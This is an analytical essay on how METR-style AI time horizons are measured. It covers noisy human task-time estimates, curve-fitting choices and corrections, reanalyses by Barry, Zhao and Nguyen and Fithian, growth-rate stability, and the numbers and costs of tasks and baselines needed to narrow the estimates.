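Evaluators increasingly rely on human task times that are estimated rather than measured. For example, OpenAI reported how often its agents completed research tasks of two to four hours, using its own estimates of how long the tasks would take a human. If those estimates were as noisy as METR's, a task estimated at just under three hours would have only about a one-in-four chance of taking between two and four. OpenAI's staff may estimate more accurately than that because they are judging familiar work.

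The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people and an AI system achieve the same improvement. METR tested this on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. To find the human cost, it interviewed two of the most active contributors and had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the work behind each improvement. Both methods gave about 16 hours for each 1% gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

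The agreement is encouraging but only weak evidence that the figure is right. Two contributors are a tiny sample, and people and AI models may make similar mistakes about how long work takes. METR called the figure very uncertain. An error in it would directly affect the result. If people needed twice as many hours, for example, an AI system would remain the cheaper option up to a higher budget.

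The interviews also showed that contributors spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work. The expenditure horizon includes that time in the human cost. METR's task lengths include dead ends within successful attempts but exclude failed attempts. The two measures therefore count hours of human work somewhat differently, even though METR produced both.

Estimated times also weaken comparisons across fields. Some defenders of METR's chart point out that other benchmarks show similar exponential trends. A reply on Transformer, which also published Witkin's essay, objects that many of those benchmarks use times guessed by the people who labelled the tasks. If these guessers all tend to overestimate how long hard problems take, several benchmarks could show the same distortion. Their agreement would still be some evidence of rapid progress, since a shared distortion would have to be very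 large to create many doublings, but it would be weaker evidence of the exact pace.

### Task lengths in the November 2026 suite

Kinniment and colleagues devote an appendix to "Difficulty Estimation and Baselining". METR relied on estimates for most of the human times in its newest suite, because timing one person on a 40-hour task takes a working week and the person may still fail.

If the new estimates are as noisy as the old ones, a task estimated at 40 hours has an 80% range of roughly 10 to 150 hours. The longest tasks may be less prone to overestimation than before. If METR set out to write tasks of about a week, an estimate of 40 hours is no longer extreme and doesn't need a large correction. Estimates for a few tasks that are much higher than the rest would still be suspect.

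Barry's error figure comes from shorter tasks that people had finished, so it may not apply to week-long tasks. Someone planning a week of programming has to anticipate more wrong turns than someone planning an afternoon, and may underestimate how much time those wrong turns will take. The new horizons are too short if METR's estimators make that mistake, and too long if they allow too much time because a task looks complicated. Estimating more tasks would not show which is happening, because the same people could make the same mistake each time. METR would need to time people on at least some of the week-long tasks and compare the results with its estimates.

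## Reanalyses of the same data: what changes when assumptions change

Even if every task length were exact, evaluators would still have to choose a curve to fit to the results. In the middle of a suite, the choice matters little because a system passes some tasks and fails others, and any sensible curve has to run between the two groups. Near the top, a strong system fails too few long tasks to show where its success rate falls to 50%. The estimate then depends on the assumed shape of the curve and on results from much shorter tasks.

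### The penalty correction

METR's correction of March 2026 shows how a small error in the fitting can matter. To fit a curve, METR finds the horizon h and slope β that make the observed passes and failures most probable. The measure of this is the log-likelihood, the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that the curve gives to what actually happened. Alexander Barry's March 2026 note for METR explains that the software had been maximising a slightly different quantity:

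10 × log-likelihood − β²

The β² term penalizes steep slopes. Statisticians sometimes add such a penalty deliberately to prevent extreme fits, but here it was a mistake and made every curve a little too flat. METR has since replaced the 10 with 100,000, which makes the penalty too small to matter.

A curve that is too flat makes strong systems look stronger and weak systems look weaker. Suppose a strong system clearly passes 80% of two-hour tasks, but the suite has too few longer tasks to show where its success rate falls to 50%. Its estimated 50% horizon is eight hours with a slope of 1 and 11.3 hours with a slope of 0.8. For a weak system, most tasks are too long, so the curve has to be extrapolated to shorter tasks. If the system passes 20% of eight-minute tasks, the same change of slope lowers its horizon from 2 minutes to 1.4.

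Removing the penalty cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier ones. It generally raised 80% horizons. METR made this correction to the calculation without any new test results.

### How failures on easy tasks lengthen the horizon

Results on very short tasks can change an estimate more than the penalty did. Barry changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes into passes. Although this improved the model's results, its estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine.

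This happens because the log-likelihood heavily penalizes failures that the curve predicts are very unlikely. If the curve predicts a 99.9% chance of success and the system fails, that failure lowers the log-likelihood by 6.9. A failure on a task with a 50% chance of success lowers it by only 0.7. A few careless mistakes on one-minute tasks can therefore count as much as many failures on day-long ones. The best fit is then a flatter curve, which predicts occasional failures on easy tasks but also falls to 50% at a longer task length.

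Barry's figures imply a slope of about 0.6 for Opus 4.6. With that slope and a 50% horizon of 12 hours, the formula predicts that the model fails about 2% of one-minute tasks. Removing the failures on short tasks raises the slope to a little over 0.9 and lowers the predicted failure rate to about 0.3%. With the steeper slope, predicted success stays high over a wider range of task lengths and then falls faster, so the 80% horizon almost doubles, to more than two hours, while the 50% horizon shrinks.

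Careless mistakes are real failures that matter to anyone relying on the system, but they are poor evidence about whether it can do work that takes a person two days. Barry found that this change substantially reduced the 50% horizon only for Opus 4.6, probably because that model's horizon was closest to the length of the longest tasks in the suite. The suite had no tasks longer than 30 hours, so little data constrained the curve at the long end.

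### Alternative curves

Barry also fitted 11 alternatives to METR's curve. Some allow for careless mistakes, for example by capping the predicted success rate at 99.5% or using a curve that approaches 100% more slowly. Others give surprising failures less weight. A few drop the S-shape, and the simplest of these averages the success rate over all tasks within a factor of two of a given length.

For Opus 4.6, the highest 50% horizon was about 1.5 times the lowest, and the highest 80% horizon was about twice the lowest. Most other models' estimates varied less. Barry cautioned that he had not spent much time on each method and that some might contain mistakes, so the range is only a rough guide to how much the choice of method matters.

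He then compared how well the methods predicted held-out results. For each AI system, he left out one task family, fitted the curve to the rest, and predicted the system's results on the missing family. A logistic curve with a single slope shared by all the systems gave the best predictions. This curve gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes instead of 12 hours.

A shared slope helps because a slope estimated from one system's results is uncertain. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, refitted METR's formula with separate slopes and found that they flattened from 0.87 for Claude Opus 4 to 0.80 for Opus 4.5 and 0.61 for Opus 4.6. The decline could be an artefact of careless mistakes at one end of the suite and missing tasks at the other, in which case a shared slope gives the better estimate. But if newer models' success rates really do fall more gradually with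 task length, a shared slope hides the change and makes their 50% horizons too short.

Barry's prediction test can't settle this for the newest models. It averages over 20 AI systems, most of them much weaker than Opus 4.6, and 197 of the 228 tasks are shorter than eight hours. A method could score best on that test and still be wrong about 20-hour tasks.

### Removing the public tasks

METR has published the instructions and solutions for 34 of the 228 tasks: one of the shortest tasks, 28 from HCAST, and all five machine-learning problems from RE-Bench. An AI developer could train a model on these, deliberately or by accident. Barry therefore recalculated every horizon using only the private tasks.

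Most 50% horizons rose or fell by 5 to 10%. Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of RE-Bench. Opus 4.5 had already passed every run on one of the five problems. On the other four, it passed 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% of its runs, while Opus 4.6 passed 100%, 100%, 86% and 100%.

Barry thinks the scores are probably legitimate, although such large gains on public tasks might suggest that Opus 4.6 had seen the solutions. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR ran simple checks and found no sign that the model had memorised the RE-Bench ones. The RE-Bench tasks are all optimisation problems, and Opus 4.6 did especially well on other optimisation problems too.

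Even a real strength can distort the estimate if the suite has few long tasks. Suppose the 31 long tasks all take eight hours and a system passes 18 of them, including all five RE-Bench problems. With a slope of 0.6 and no other tasks affecting the fit, its horizon is 8 × (18/13)^(1/0.6), or about 13.8 hours. Without RE-Bench, it has 13 passes and 13 failures, so its horizon is eight hours. In this example, removing five of 228 tasks lowers the estimate by 42%, close to the drop Barry found.

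The published figures for Opus 4.6 therefore cover a wide range:

| Method | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's corrected method, all tasks | 11 h 59 min |
| Failures on tasks under 15 minutes changed to passes | about 9 h |
| One slope for all systems | about 8 h 20 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, corrected for noise in human times | 5 h 20 min |

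Every alternative estimate in the table lies inside METR's confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, but all of them are lower than METR's own estimate, and the last is close to the bottom of the interval. None is near 30 hours, although someone who saw only the interval might think 30 hours as plausible as six.

Rules about which tasks and runs to include can also change the estimates a great deal. Zhao's analysis gives GPT-5.2 a horizon of about 17 hours and Opus 4.6 one of about 11. This reverses METR's order, which put GPT-5.2 at about six hours, half its figure for Opus 4.6. Zhao used only tasks with at least two runs, excluded runs with fatal errors, and acknowledges that the procedure differs from METR's. The paper studies how AI systems fail during a task and estimates horizons only as a by-product, so its results are no reason to rank GPT-5.2 higher, but they do show how unstable the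 ranking is near the top of the suite.

### Nguyen and Fithian's refitted horizons

All of Barry's logistic curves rely on METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of task length. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption and used two statistical models to estimate from the data how human time relates to difficulty for AI systems.

Model 1 replaces the logarithm of task length with a smooth curve that can bend but never goes down. All 26 AI systems share this curve and a single slope. Barry also tried flexible curves, but he fitted a separate one for each system. The shared curve is fitted to far more data, which is probably why it predicted better than his curves did.

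Model 2 also gives each task its own difficulty, starting from the difficulty expected for its length and adjusting for the task's family and the task itself. The chance of success depends on the gap between a system's ability and the task's difficulty. If most systems fail a ten-minute task but normally pass tasks of that length, the model assigns it a high difficulty regardless of how long it takes humans. The model also accounts for the similarity between repeated runs.

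To test the models, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups. They fitted each model to four groups and predicted the results in the fifth, repeating this until each group had been left out once. They scored the predictions in 12 ways, which differed in how they measured error and how much weight they gave to large families. Both models scored better than the shared-slope logistic curve on all 12, but the scores are not independent because they use the same predictions. For most individual AI systems, the improvement was too uncertain to distinguish from no improvement, so the evidence comes mainly from pooling all 26 systems.

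The flexible curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes (see the first section). METR's straight line can't follow that stretch, so it fits worst for AI systems whose horizons fall there. The horizons that changed most were those of six GPT-4-era systems, which had horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. A system with a 4-minute horizon and one with a 15-minute horizon would also have fairly similar chances of success on tasks of any length, although METR's chart shows nearly two doublings between them.

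For the strongest systems, the new curves nearly coincide with METR's. This supports METR's figures less than it may seem to, because a flexible curve bends only where there are enough results, and there are many more tasks of a few minutes than of more than eight hours. If difficulty levelled off or rose sharply above 16 hours, this would be hard to detect from the five tasks of that length. Nguyen and Fithian warn that the roughly straight relationship may not hold for tasks longer than those in the current suite.

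Model 2 also estimates each system's general ability, without converting it into hours. Nguyen and Fithian rescaled these estimates to fit on METR's chart, and the rescaled values matched METR's horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match). Model 2's own horizons matched METR's less closely. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of how ability has grown, even where its figures in minutes are wrong.

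### Why the curve cannot show how risk changes during a task

Some researchers have used these curves to study how an AI system's risk of failing changes during a task. They borrow from survival analysis, treating the system's failure like a patient's death. If a system's success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer, its risk of failing might seem to fall as it works, so a system that has completed ten hours of work would have a good chance of completing the next ten. Toby Ord, a philosopher, initially proposed that the risk was constant, which would give each system a half-life. In February 2026, he concluded that the risk declines as a task goes on.

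Zhao shows that a curve of success rate against task length can't establish that the risk of failure falls as a task goes on, because the curve compares different tasks. Suppose a system has a constant 10% risk of failing in each hour of an easy task and a constant 50% risk in each hour of a hard one, and half the tasks of every length are hard. Its average success rate is 70% on one-hour tasks, 53% on two-hour tasks and 43% on three-hour tasks. If someone treated these as successive stages of one task, the risk would appear to fall from 30% in the first hour to 24% in the second and 19% in the third.

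Zhao proves that rising, constant and falling risk can all produce exactly the same S-shaped curve when its slope is below 1. More tasks therefore would not show which kind of risk produced the curve. The proof follows from established results in survival analysis, so this part of the argument is hard to dispute.

Repeated runs contain some of the missing information. In the example, two attempts at a one-hour task both succeed 53% of the time, which is also the success rate on two-hour tasks. These rates are equal whenever the risk is constant, because two one-hour attempts carry the same total risk as one two-hour attempt. If risk rose during a task, the success rate on two-hour tasks would be lower than the rate at which two one-hour attempts both succeed.

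When Zhao applied this test to METR's runs, no model's results clearly showed falling risk. In Time Horizon 1.1, the results for nine of the ten strongest models pointed to rising risk. But when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on, none of the ten models' results clearly showed rising risk.

The test also relies on assumptions that evaluators can't check with METR's data. It assumes that runs on the same task are independent and that a two-hour task behaves like a one-hour task that goes on for longer. If long tasks are harder from the start than their human times suggest, the results would look as if the risk of failure rose during the task. To separate the two explanations, evaluators would have to test systems on versions of the same task at several lengths, which METR's suite doesn't include. For now, the data give no reason to expect that a system's risk of failure falls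 as it works through a long task.

### Why growth rates are more stable than single estimates

As earlier sections explained, an error that would ruin a single estimate barely changes a trend over many doublings but can distort a short one. Suppose the true doubling time is four months, leading models appear at regular intervals, and evaluators fit a straight line to the logarithms of their horizons. The table shows the doubling time they would find with two kinds of error:

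| Period and number of leading models | Only the newest horizon is too long, by a factor of two | Error grows evenly to a factor of two |
|---|---|---|
| Six years, 12 models | 3.9 months | 3.8 months |
| Two years, 8 models | 3.6 months | 3.4 months |
| One year, 5 models | 3.2 months | 3.0 months |

Failures on easy tasks and the inclusion of RE-Bench could distort the trend in this way, because both lengthened Opus 4.6's horizon much more than the horizons of older models.

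On METR's first suite, time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In January 2026, METR's table for Time Horizon 1.1 gave doubling times of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. Horizons grow about sevenfold in a year at the 131-day rate and about 17-fold at the 89-day rate. Moving the starting date by one year therefore changes a forecast much more than most of the statistical choices above.

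The 89-day doubling time also predates the penalty correction. At that rate, horizons double about eight times in two years. If the penalty had inflated horizons by an amount that grew steadily over those two years, and correcting it lowered the newest horizon by 20%, the doubling time would rise only to about 93 days.

Changing the tasks can have a larger effect. METR warned in January that the trend was somewhat sensitive to the mix of tasks. It also said that it could not compare the two suites' growth rates over the whole period because it had not re-estimated the horizons of models from before 2023. Newsroom America describes METR's original chart as showing a doubling every four months. Kinniment and colleagues used a new suite in November, so a doubling time calculated from their horizons and the older ones together would reflect the change of tasks as well as progress.

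The 80% horizon may also grow at a different rate from the 50% horizon. Using METR's data, AISI estimates that 80% horizons have doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, while METR estimates that 50% horizons have doubled every 89 days since 2024. The different starting dates may explain some of the gap. Flatter slopes for newer models would also produce a gap, because they would lengthen 50% horizons more than 80% horizons. If all systems have the same slope, the 80% horizon is a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon, and both grow at the same rate. The method that made the best predictions in Barry's test assumes a common slope, so it cannot detect a difference in growth rates.

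### Comparisons between models

Errors that two models share partly cancel when the models are compared, unless a few tasks suit one model much better than the other. The private-task test gives an example. On the full suite, Opus 4.6's horizon was about twice GPT-5.2's, but without the public tasks it fell to 7 hours 11 minutes. If removing those tasks changed GPT-5.2's horizon of about six hours by no more than 10%, as was typical of other models, Opus 4.6 would be ahead by between a tenth and a third. Most of the jump that Lee warned might be a statistical artefact therefore depends on whether five problems belong in the suite.

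### Whether growth is speeding up

Jonas Moss's February 2026 reanalysis, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argues that METR's results are compatible with more than one path of growth. This matters for forecasting because a steady doubling time and a shrinking one lead to very different forecasts.

A simple calculation shows why this is plausible. Suppose horizons double three times a year on one path, while on another the pace rises evenly from 2.5 to 3.5 doublings a year over two years. Both paths start at the same horizon and reach 12 hours after two years. In between, they differ by at most a quarter of a doubling, or about 19%. METR's confidence intervals for single models are far wider, with upper limits typically at least three times the lower ones.

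Two years later, the two projections differ by a factor of four. Steady growth gives a horizon of 768 hours, or about four and a half months of full-time work. If the pace keeps rising at the same rate, the horizon is 3,072 hours, or about a year and a half. Measuring more models would help to distinguish the two, but errors that affect only the strongest models could still make steady growth look like acceleration.

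Moss also claims in the title that 80% horizons are wrong by an order of magnitude. According to Zhao, Moss allowed tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty, which separates a system's success on a typical task from its average success over all tasks of that length. Unusually hard and unusually easy tasks roughly balance at 50%, but at 80% an easy task can raise the chance of success by at most 20 percentage points, while a hard one can lower it by up to 80. The average therefore drops to 80% at a shorter task length than success on a typical task does. Moss found that this distinction can change the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten. Both horizons are legitimate, but someone choosing an AI system for a varied workload needs the one based on the average over all tasks.

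Evidence from outside the time-horizon data supports some acceleration, at least at one company. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports on a METR study of Anthropic's internal data. Using a combined index of benchmark results, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall judgement was a wider range, 1.3 to 3 times.

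An index that combines many benchmarks depends less on a handful of long tasks, so the result doesn't hinge on whether Opus 4.6 had a 12-hour horizon. But METR cautioned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the improvement. Growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later change in pace look bigger than it was. Outsiders can't examine the calculation closely because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

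## How many tasks, runs and human baselines would narrow the estimates

Choosing a different curve cannot make up for long tasks that nobody has written or timed. The number of additional tasks evaluators need depends on what they want to claim. Showing that a system usually succeeds at eight-hour work takes far fewer tasks than estimating its time horizon to within 25%. The sample sizes and prices below are original calculations unless a source is named, and each depends on the assumptions stated with it.

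### Showing reliability at one task length

Suppose a system attempts n independent tasks of the same length, once each, and passes them all. If its true pass rate were p, the chance of this would be pⁿ. Evaluators can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is above p when pⁿ is 0.05 or less, so 14 straight passes are enough to exclude a pass rate of 80%. Earlier sections required 17 because they used two-sided intervals, which leave 2.5% at each end, while this limit is one-sided.

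| Pass rate to exceed | Tasks, if the system passes all | Tasks, if it fails one |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 8 |
| 80% | 14 | 22 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

Planning for a perfect score is optimistic. A system with a true pass rate of 99.5% fails half as often as the 99% standard allows, but it has a 22% chance of passing 299 tasks in a row. To give it an 80% chance of showing that it meets the standard, evaluators would need more than 1,900 tasks and have to allow up to 12 failures.

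In a January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa estimated that measuring a 99% time horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths, almost exactly the number in the table. If each band covered one doubling, the range from one minute to 16 hours would have about ten bands and need 3,000 tasks, 13 times as many as METR's current suite has. Kwa asked for diversity because a set of similar tasks could leave out the kind that would make the system fail in actual use. Similar tasks are also not statistically independent, so 300 of them would narrow the estimate less than 300 independent tasks would.

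He also required that far fewer than 1% of the tasks be faulty. If 1% had broken scoring or impossible instructions, a set of 299 would contain about three such tasks and have only a 5% chance of containing none, so even a perfect system would usually fail the test. At a fault rate of 0.1%, the chance of having no faulty tasks rises to 74%. Kwa pointed out that if faults capped every system's score at 98%, METR would estimate every system's 99% horizon as zero. The requirement is demanding, given that METR removed 9% of the tasks in its first suite when it revised them.

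The tasks would also have to be very short, because a system's 99% horizon is much shorter than its 50% horizon. METR notes that such tasks are harder to design and that it is harder to measure reliably how long people take on them.

### Locating the time horizon

For a time horizon, evaluators need to know where the success rate crosses 50%, so they need failures as well as passes. The precision of the estimate follows from the logistic curve in three steps:

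1. If ln h rises by a small amount d, the predicted chance of passing a task rises by about β × p(1 − p) × d. The expected number of passes in the whole set rises by βd × Σp(1 − p), where Σ means the sum over all tasks.
2. If the tasks are independent and the system attempts each once, the number of passes varies by chance with a standard deviation of √Σp(1 − p).
3. The standard error of ln h is the value of d at which these two quantities are equal:

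SE(ln h) ≈ 1 / (β√Σp(1 − p))

The 95% interval then runs from the estimated horizon divided by exp(1.96 × SE) to the estimated horizon multiplied by the same factor. The formula assumes that the logistic curve is correct and the task lengths are exact. It also holds when the slope is unknown, provided the tasks lie evenly on both sides of the horizon. It is unreliable when a system fails only a few tasks, because the interval then becomes lopsided.

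The answer depends heavily on the slope β, which METR's publications express in two ways. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average slope of roughly 0.6 for the first suite. In that paper, a slope of 0.25 means the odds of failure rise by a factor of 1.28 when task length doubles, so the slope is measured per doubling. The formula uses natural logarithms, so 0.6 per doubling becomes 0.6 ÷ 0.693, or about 0.87. Claude Opus 4.6 had a flatter curve, with a slope of about 0.6 in natural logarithms.

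The table shows how many tasks are needed to keep the 95% interval within a given factor of the estimate in each direction. The counts are based on one run per task and a mean p(1 − p) of about 0.2 when the tasks lie on both sides of the horizon.

| Design | Within a factor of 2 | Within 1.5 | Within 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope 0.87, independent tasks around the horizon | 53 | 156 | 515 |
| Slope 0.6, independent tasks around the horizon | 110 | 325 | 1,070 |
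| Slope 0.6, about three tasks per family | 215 | 630 | 2,080 |
| Slope 0.6, no task longer than the horizon | 390 | 1,140 | 3,770 |
| Slope 0.6, longest task half the horizon | 970 | 2,820 | 9,320 |
| Slope 0.6, for the 80% horizon | 360 | 1,040 | 3,440 |

METR's results are roughly consistent with the formula. On Time Horizon 1.1, METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 an interval of about a factor of 2.1 in each direction. With that model's slope of 0.8, the formula would require 57 independent, well-placed tasks to produce an interval that wide. METR had 162 tasks longer than about a minute, but many belonged to the same families or were so easy for the model that they added little information.

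A smaller set of tasks near the horizon is not enough on its own. *How to game the METR plot* criticised the first suite for having only 14 tasks between one and four hours. For a system with a two-hour horizon and a slope of 0.87, those tasks alone would locate the horizon only to within a factor of 3.4. METR's published intervals for such systems were narrower because tasks outside that range also affected the fit, which made the result depend more on the shape of the curve.

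The row for task families assumes METR's average of 2.9 tasks per family and a correlation of 0.5 between results in the same family, which makes the required suite almost twice as large. Nobody has published that correlation for the newest systems, and unequal family sizes would require even more tasks.

A shortage of tasks above the horizon is more damaging, because one of these tasks can narrow the estimate as much as several shorter ones. If every task is shorter than the horizon, a longer horizon can produce almost the same results as a flatter curve. Evaluators have to estimate the horizon and the slope together, so they need 3.5 times as many tasks. If the longest task is only half as long as the horizon, they need nearly nine times as many.

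Such tasks would have to be very long. With a slope of 0.6, a mean p(1 − p) of 0.2 corresponds to tasks spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, from 1/19 of the horizon to 19 times the horizon. Around a 12-hour horizon, the tasks would range from 37 minutes to 233 hours, which is almost six weeks of full-time work. With a slope of 0.87, they would range from about an hour and a half to 94 hours.

The last row of the table shows that AISI's preferred measure, the 80% horizon, needs more data if the tasks are centred on the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon depends on both the crossing point and the slope, so uncertainty in the slope widens its interval. Centring the tasks on the 80% horizon would reduce the extra data needed, and those tasks would be shorter and cheaper.

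### How many people should attempt each task

The number of successful baselines a task needs depends on how much people's times vary. Alexander Barry's note for METR put the standard deviation of the log of a single successful time at 0.78. If n people succeed independently, a 95% interval for the task's length extends by a factor of exp(1.96 × 0.78/√n) in each direction. Getting within a factor of two takes five successes, a factor of 1.5 takes 15, and a factor of 1.25 takes 47. An expert estimate provides about half as much information as a baseline.

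These numbers count successes, not attempts. Kwa and colleagues report that people often succeeded less than half the time on the longer tasks, so five successes could take more than ten attempts. They calculated a 50% time horizon of only about an hour and a half for the baseliners themselves. They consider this artificially low, partly because the pay scheme encouraged people to guess quickly or give up and move to another task.

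METR's usual four attempts per task are too few to measure a task's length precisely, but estimating time horizons doesn't require a precise length for every task.

### Whether to add a task, a baseline or a run

For a task near the horizon, the result of a single run adds much more random error than the measurement of the task's length. With a slope of 0.6 and p(1 − p) of 0.2, a typical error in an expert's estimate of the length changes the predicted chance of success by about 13 percentage points, and a typical error in a single baseline changes it by nine. The pass-or-fail result of a single run has a standard deviation of 45 points.

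Because variances add, an expert estimate increases the variance from one task by about 8%, and a single baseline increases it by about 4%. Replacing the estimate with a baseline therefore makes the horizon only slightly more precise. Adding a new task with only an expert estimate improves precision about 30 times as much, assuming the errors are independent and the new task is equally close to the horizon.

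The value of extra runs compared with new tasks depends on how strongly results on the same task are correlated. If the correlation is two thirds, a second run adds a fifth of an independent observation, and a seventh adds about 1/65. Evaluators would do better to write another task than to add a seventh run, unless the task costs about 65 times as much as the run. With the same correlation, running each task six times instead of once would reduce the number of tasks required in the table from 110 to about 80.

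This strongly favours new tasks for reducing random error, but adding tasks would narrow the interval around a biased estimate without correcting the bias. If METR's experts overestimate the lengths of all long tasks by 50%, the horizons of the strongest systems will be too long by a similar factor, whether the suite has 100 such tasks or 1,000. Barry's noise analysis suggested that random errors in the lengths also bias those horizons upwards.

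Evaluators could measure the shared error by timing people on a random sample of the tasks that have estimates. If each sampled task has one successful timed run, the difference between the logarithms of the estimate and the measured time has a standard deviation of √(0.78² + 1.05²), or 1.31. Timing 14 tasks would measure the average error to within a factor of two, 40 tasks to within a factor of 1.5, and 132 tasks to within a factor of 1.25.

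METR could begin with the 26 tasks of eight hours or more that lack valid human times. It would have to choose the sample before knowing which tasks people could finish, and keep recruiting people for the hard ones. If it dropped the tasks nobody completed, the check would cover only the easier tasks and might miss the largest errors.

### What a programme would cost

For their 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 timed attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. Attempts at the shortest tasks took seconds, so nearly all the hours came from 558 attempts at longer tasks. Of those, 286 succeeded, which works out to almost nine paid hours per success. At the $50 to $100 an hour that Witkin reported, this time would have cost about $126,000 to $253,000 before bonuses.

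A programme for today's strongest systems would cost more because the tasks are longer. If the slope is 0.6, evaluators would need 110 independent tasks to locate a 12-hour horizon to within a factor of two. The tasks would range from 37 minutes to 233 hours, with an average length of 39 hours. The table assumes that people cost $100 an hour including bonuses, that half of all attempts succeed, and that failures take as long as successes.

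| Human baselines | Paid hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One success on each of 14 tasks | 1,100 | $110,000 |
| One success on each of 40 tasks | 3,140 | $314,000 |
| One success on each of 110 tasks | 8,620 | $862,000 |
| Five successes on each of 110 tasks | 43,120 | $4.3 million |

If only a quarter of attempts succeeded, every figure would double. With a slope of 0.87, the programme would be much cheaper. It would need 53 tasks averaging 22 hours each, and getting one success on every task would cost about $240,000 in total.

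Running the AI system costs much less. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates that leading models complete tasks at their 50% horizon for roughly 3% of the cost of paying people to do them. If the same percentage applied to longer and shorter tasks, one run of all 110 tasks would cost about $13,000 and six runs about $78,000. A failed run might cost more than a successful one if the system kept working until it reached its limit.

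These prices leave out the cost of writing the tasks, which is the largest unknown and for which Kwa gave no figure. In the comparison above, a new task improved precision about 30 times as much as replacing an expert's estimate with one baseline. For a 12-hour task, a successful baseline costs $2,400 if half the attempts succeed. If the experts' estimates have no serious shared bias, a new task of that length would therefore be the better purchase as long as it cost less than about $70,000 to write.

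On purely statistical grounds, the best plan would be to write many tasks, use expert estimates for most of them, and time people on a random sample of about 14 to 40. With 40 timed tasks and six AI runs per task, this would cost about $390,000, plus the cost of writing the tasks.

The suite would not stay useful for long. If horizons double every four months, a 12-hour horizon would grow to match the length of the suite's longest tasks in about 17 months. Evaluators would then need 3.5 times as many tasks for the same precision. METR has already had this problem with Time Horizon 1.1, which its February 2026 progress report described as nearly saturated within weeks of its release (METR, 2026).

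### Choosing tasks near the horizon

The information a task provides about the horizon is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success. The value of p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 50%, 0.09 at 90%, and about 0.01 at 99%, so one task at 50% is as informative as about 25 tasks at 99%.

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) used this principle to shorten existing tests by keeping only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier AI systems solved. Across eight benchmarks and 33 scaffolds, this method removed 44 to 70% of the tasks while largely preserving the ranking of the systems. One benchmark, SciCode, had only four tasks in that range, too few for the method to work.

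Predicted rankings stayed more accurate than predicted scores. Across several tests, the correlation between predicted and actual rankings stayed between 0.90 and 0.96. For scores, R² fell from 0.90 to 0.65 when Ndzomga predicted results for a scaffold that had not been used to choose the tasks. In the worst case for rankings, the best selection method still put about 90% of pairs in the right order.

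This result is more useful for leaderboards than for time horizons, because a horizon is an absolute measure. Choosing tasks by past success can also distort a horizon. If evaluators keep only the long tasks that earlier systems sometimes passed, they discard the hardest ones and make every horizon look longer. Choosing tasks by how long they take humans avoids this, but evaluators then need a rough idea of the new system's horizon in advance.

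Dropping tasks also saves money only on runs, which are the cheapest part of the work. Ndzomga reports that a run on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, cost a median of $163. Dropping half the tasks would save a modest amount on each run, but evaluators would already have paid to write and time them. For METR and AISI, the principle is mainly useful for deciding which tasks to write next.

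### Comparing two systems on the same tasks

Someone who wants to know whether a new model is better than the last one may not need either model's exact horizon, only a task-by-task comparison of the two. Miller gives a formula for the number of independent tasks this needs:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ²_A/K_A + σ²_B/K_B) / δ²

Here δ is the difference in average pass rates that evaluators want to detect. ω² measures how much the difference between the two systems' chances of success varies from task to task. For each system, σ² is the chance variation between runs and K is the number of runs per task. The constants 1.96 and 0.84 give a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

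In Miller's example, detecting a three-point difference takes 969 questions, with ω² set at 1/9 and no variation between runs. The 1/9 seems to be a slip. Miller assumes that each system's chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 100% and that the two systems' chances have a correlation of 0.5, which makes ω² 1/12 and reduces the number of questions to about 727.

Time horizons usually involve much larger differences. With a slope of 0.6, doubling a system's horizon raises its success rate on tasks at the old horizon from 50% to about 60%. Under the same assumptions about the chances of success, σ² is 1/6 for each system. To detect the doubling, evaluators would need about 104 independent tasks near the horizon with six runs per task, or about 310 with one run per task.

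If METR's 31 tasks of eight hours or more were all independent and near the horizon, the smallest difference they could reliably detect would be 19 percentage points, or almost a fourfold difference in horizon. With six tasks like AISI's, it would be 43 points. Both calculations use the normal approximation, which is very rough for six tasks.

Extra runs are more useful when the question is only about a fixed set of tasks. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) recommends about nine runs per system to detect a two-point improvement and 36 to detect a one-point improvement. These figures are based on typical run-to-run variation and an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. They don't include the uncertainty from choosing the tasks, so 36 runs would not show that one system is better on new tasks.

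Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, asked how much of a benchmark evaluators must run to reach the same verdict on two systems as they would from the full benchmark. Huang replayed completed results in random order and stopped at various points. A partial run counted as sufficient if it led to wrongly favouring or wrongly rejecting a system in no more than 5% of the relevant cases, included every group of tasks in roughly the right proportion, and left no more than a quarter of comparisons undecided.

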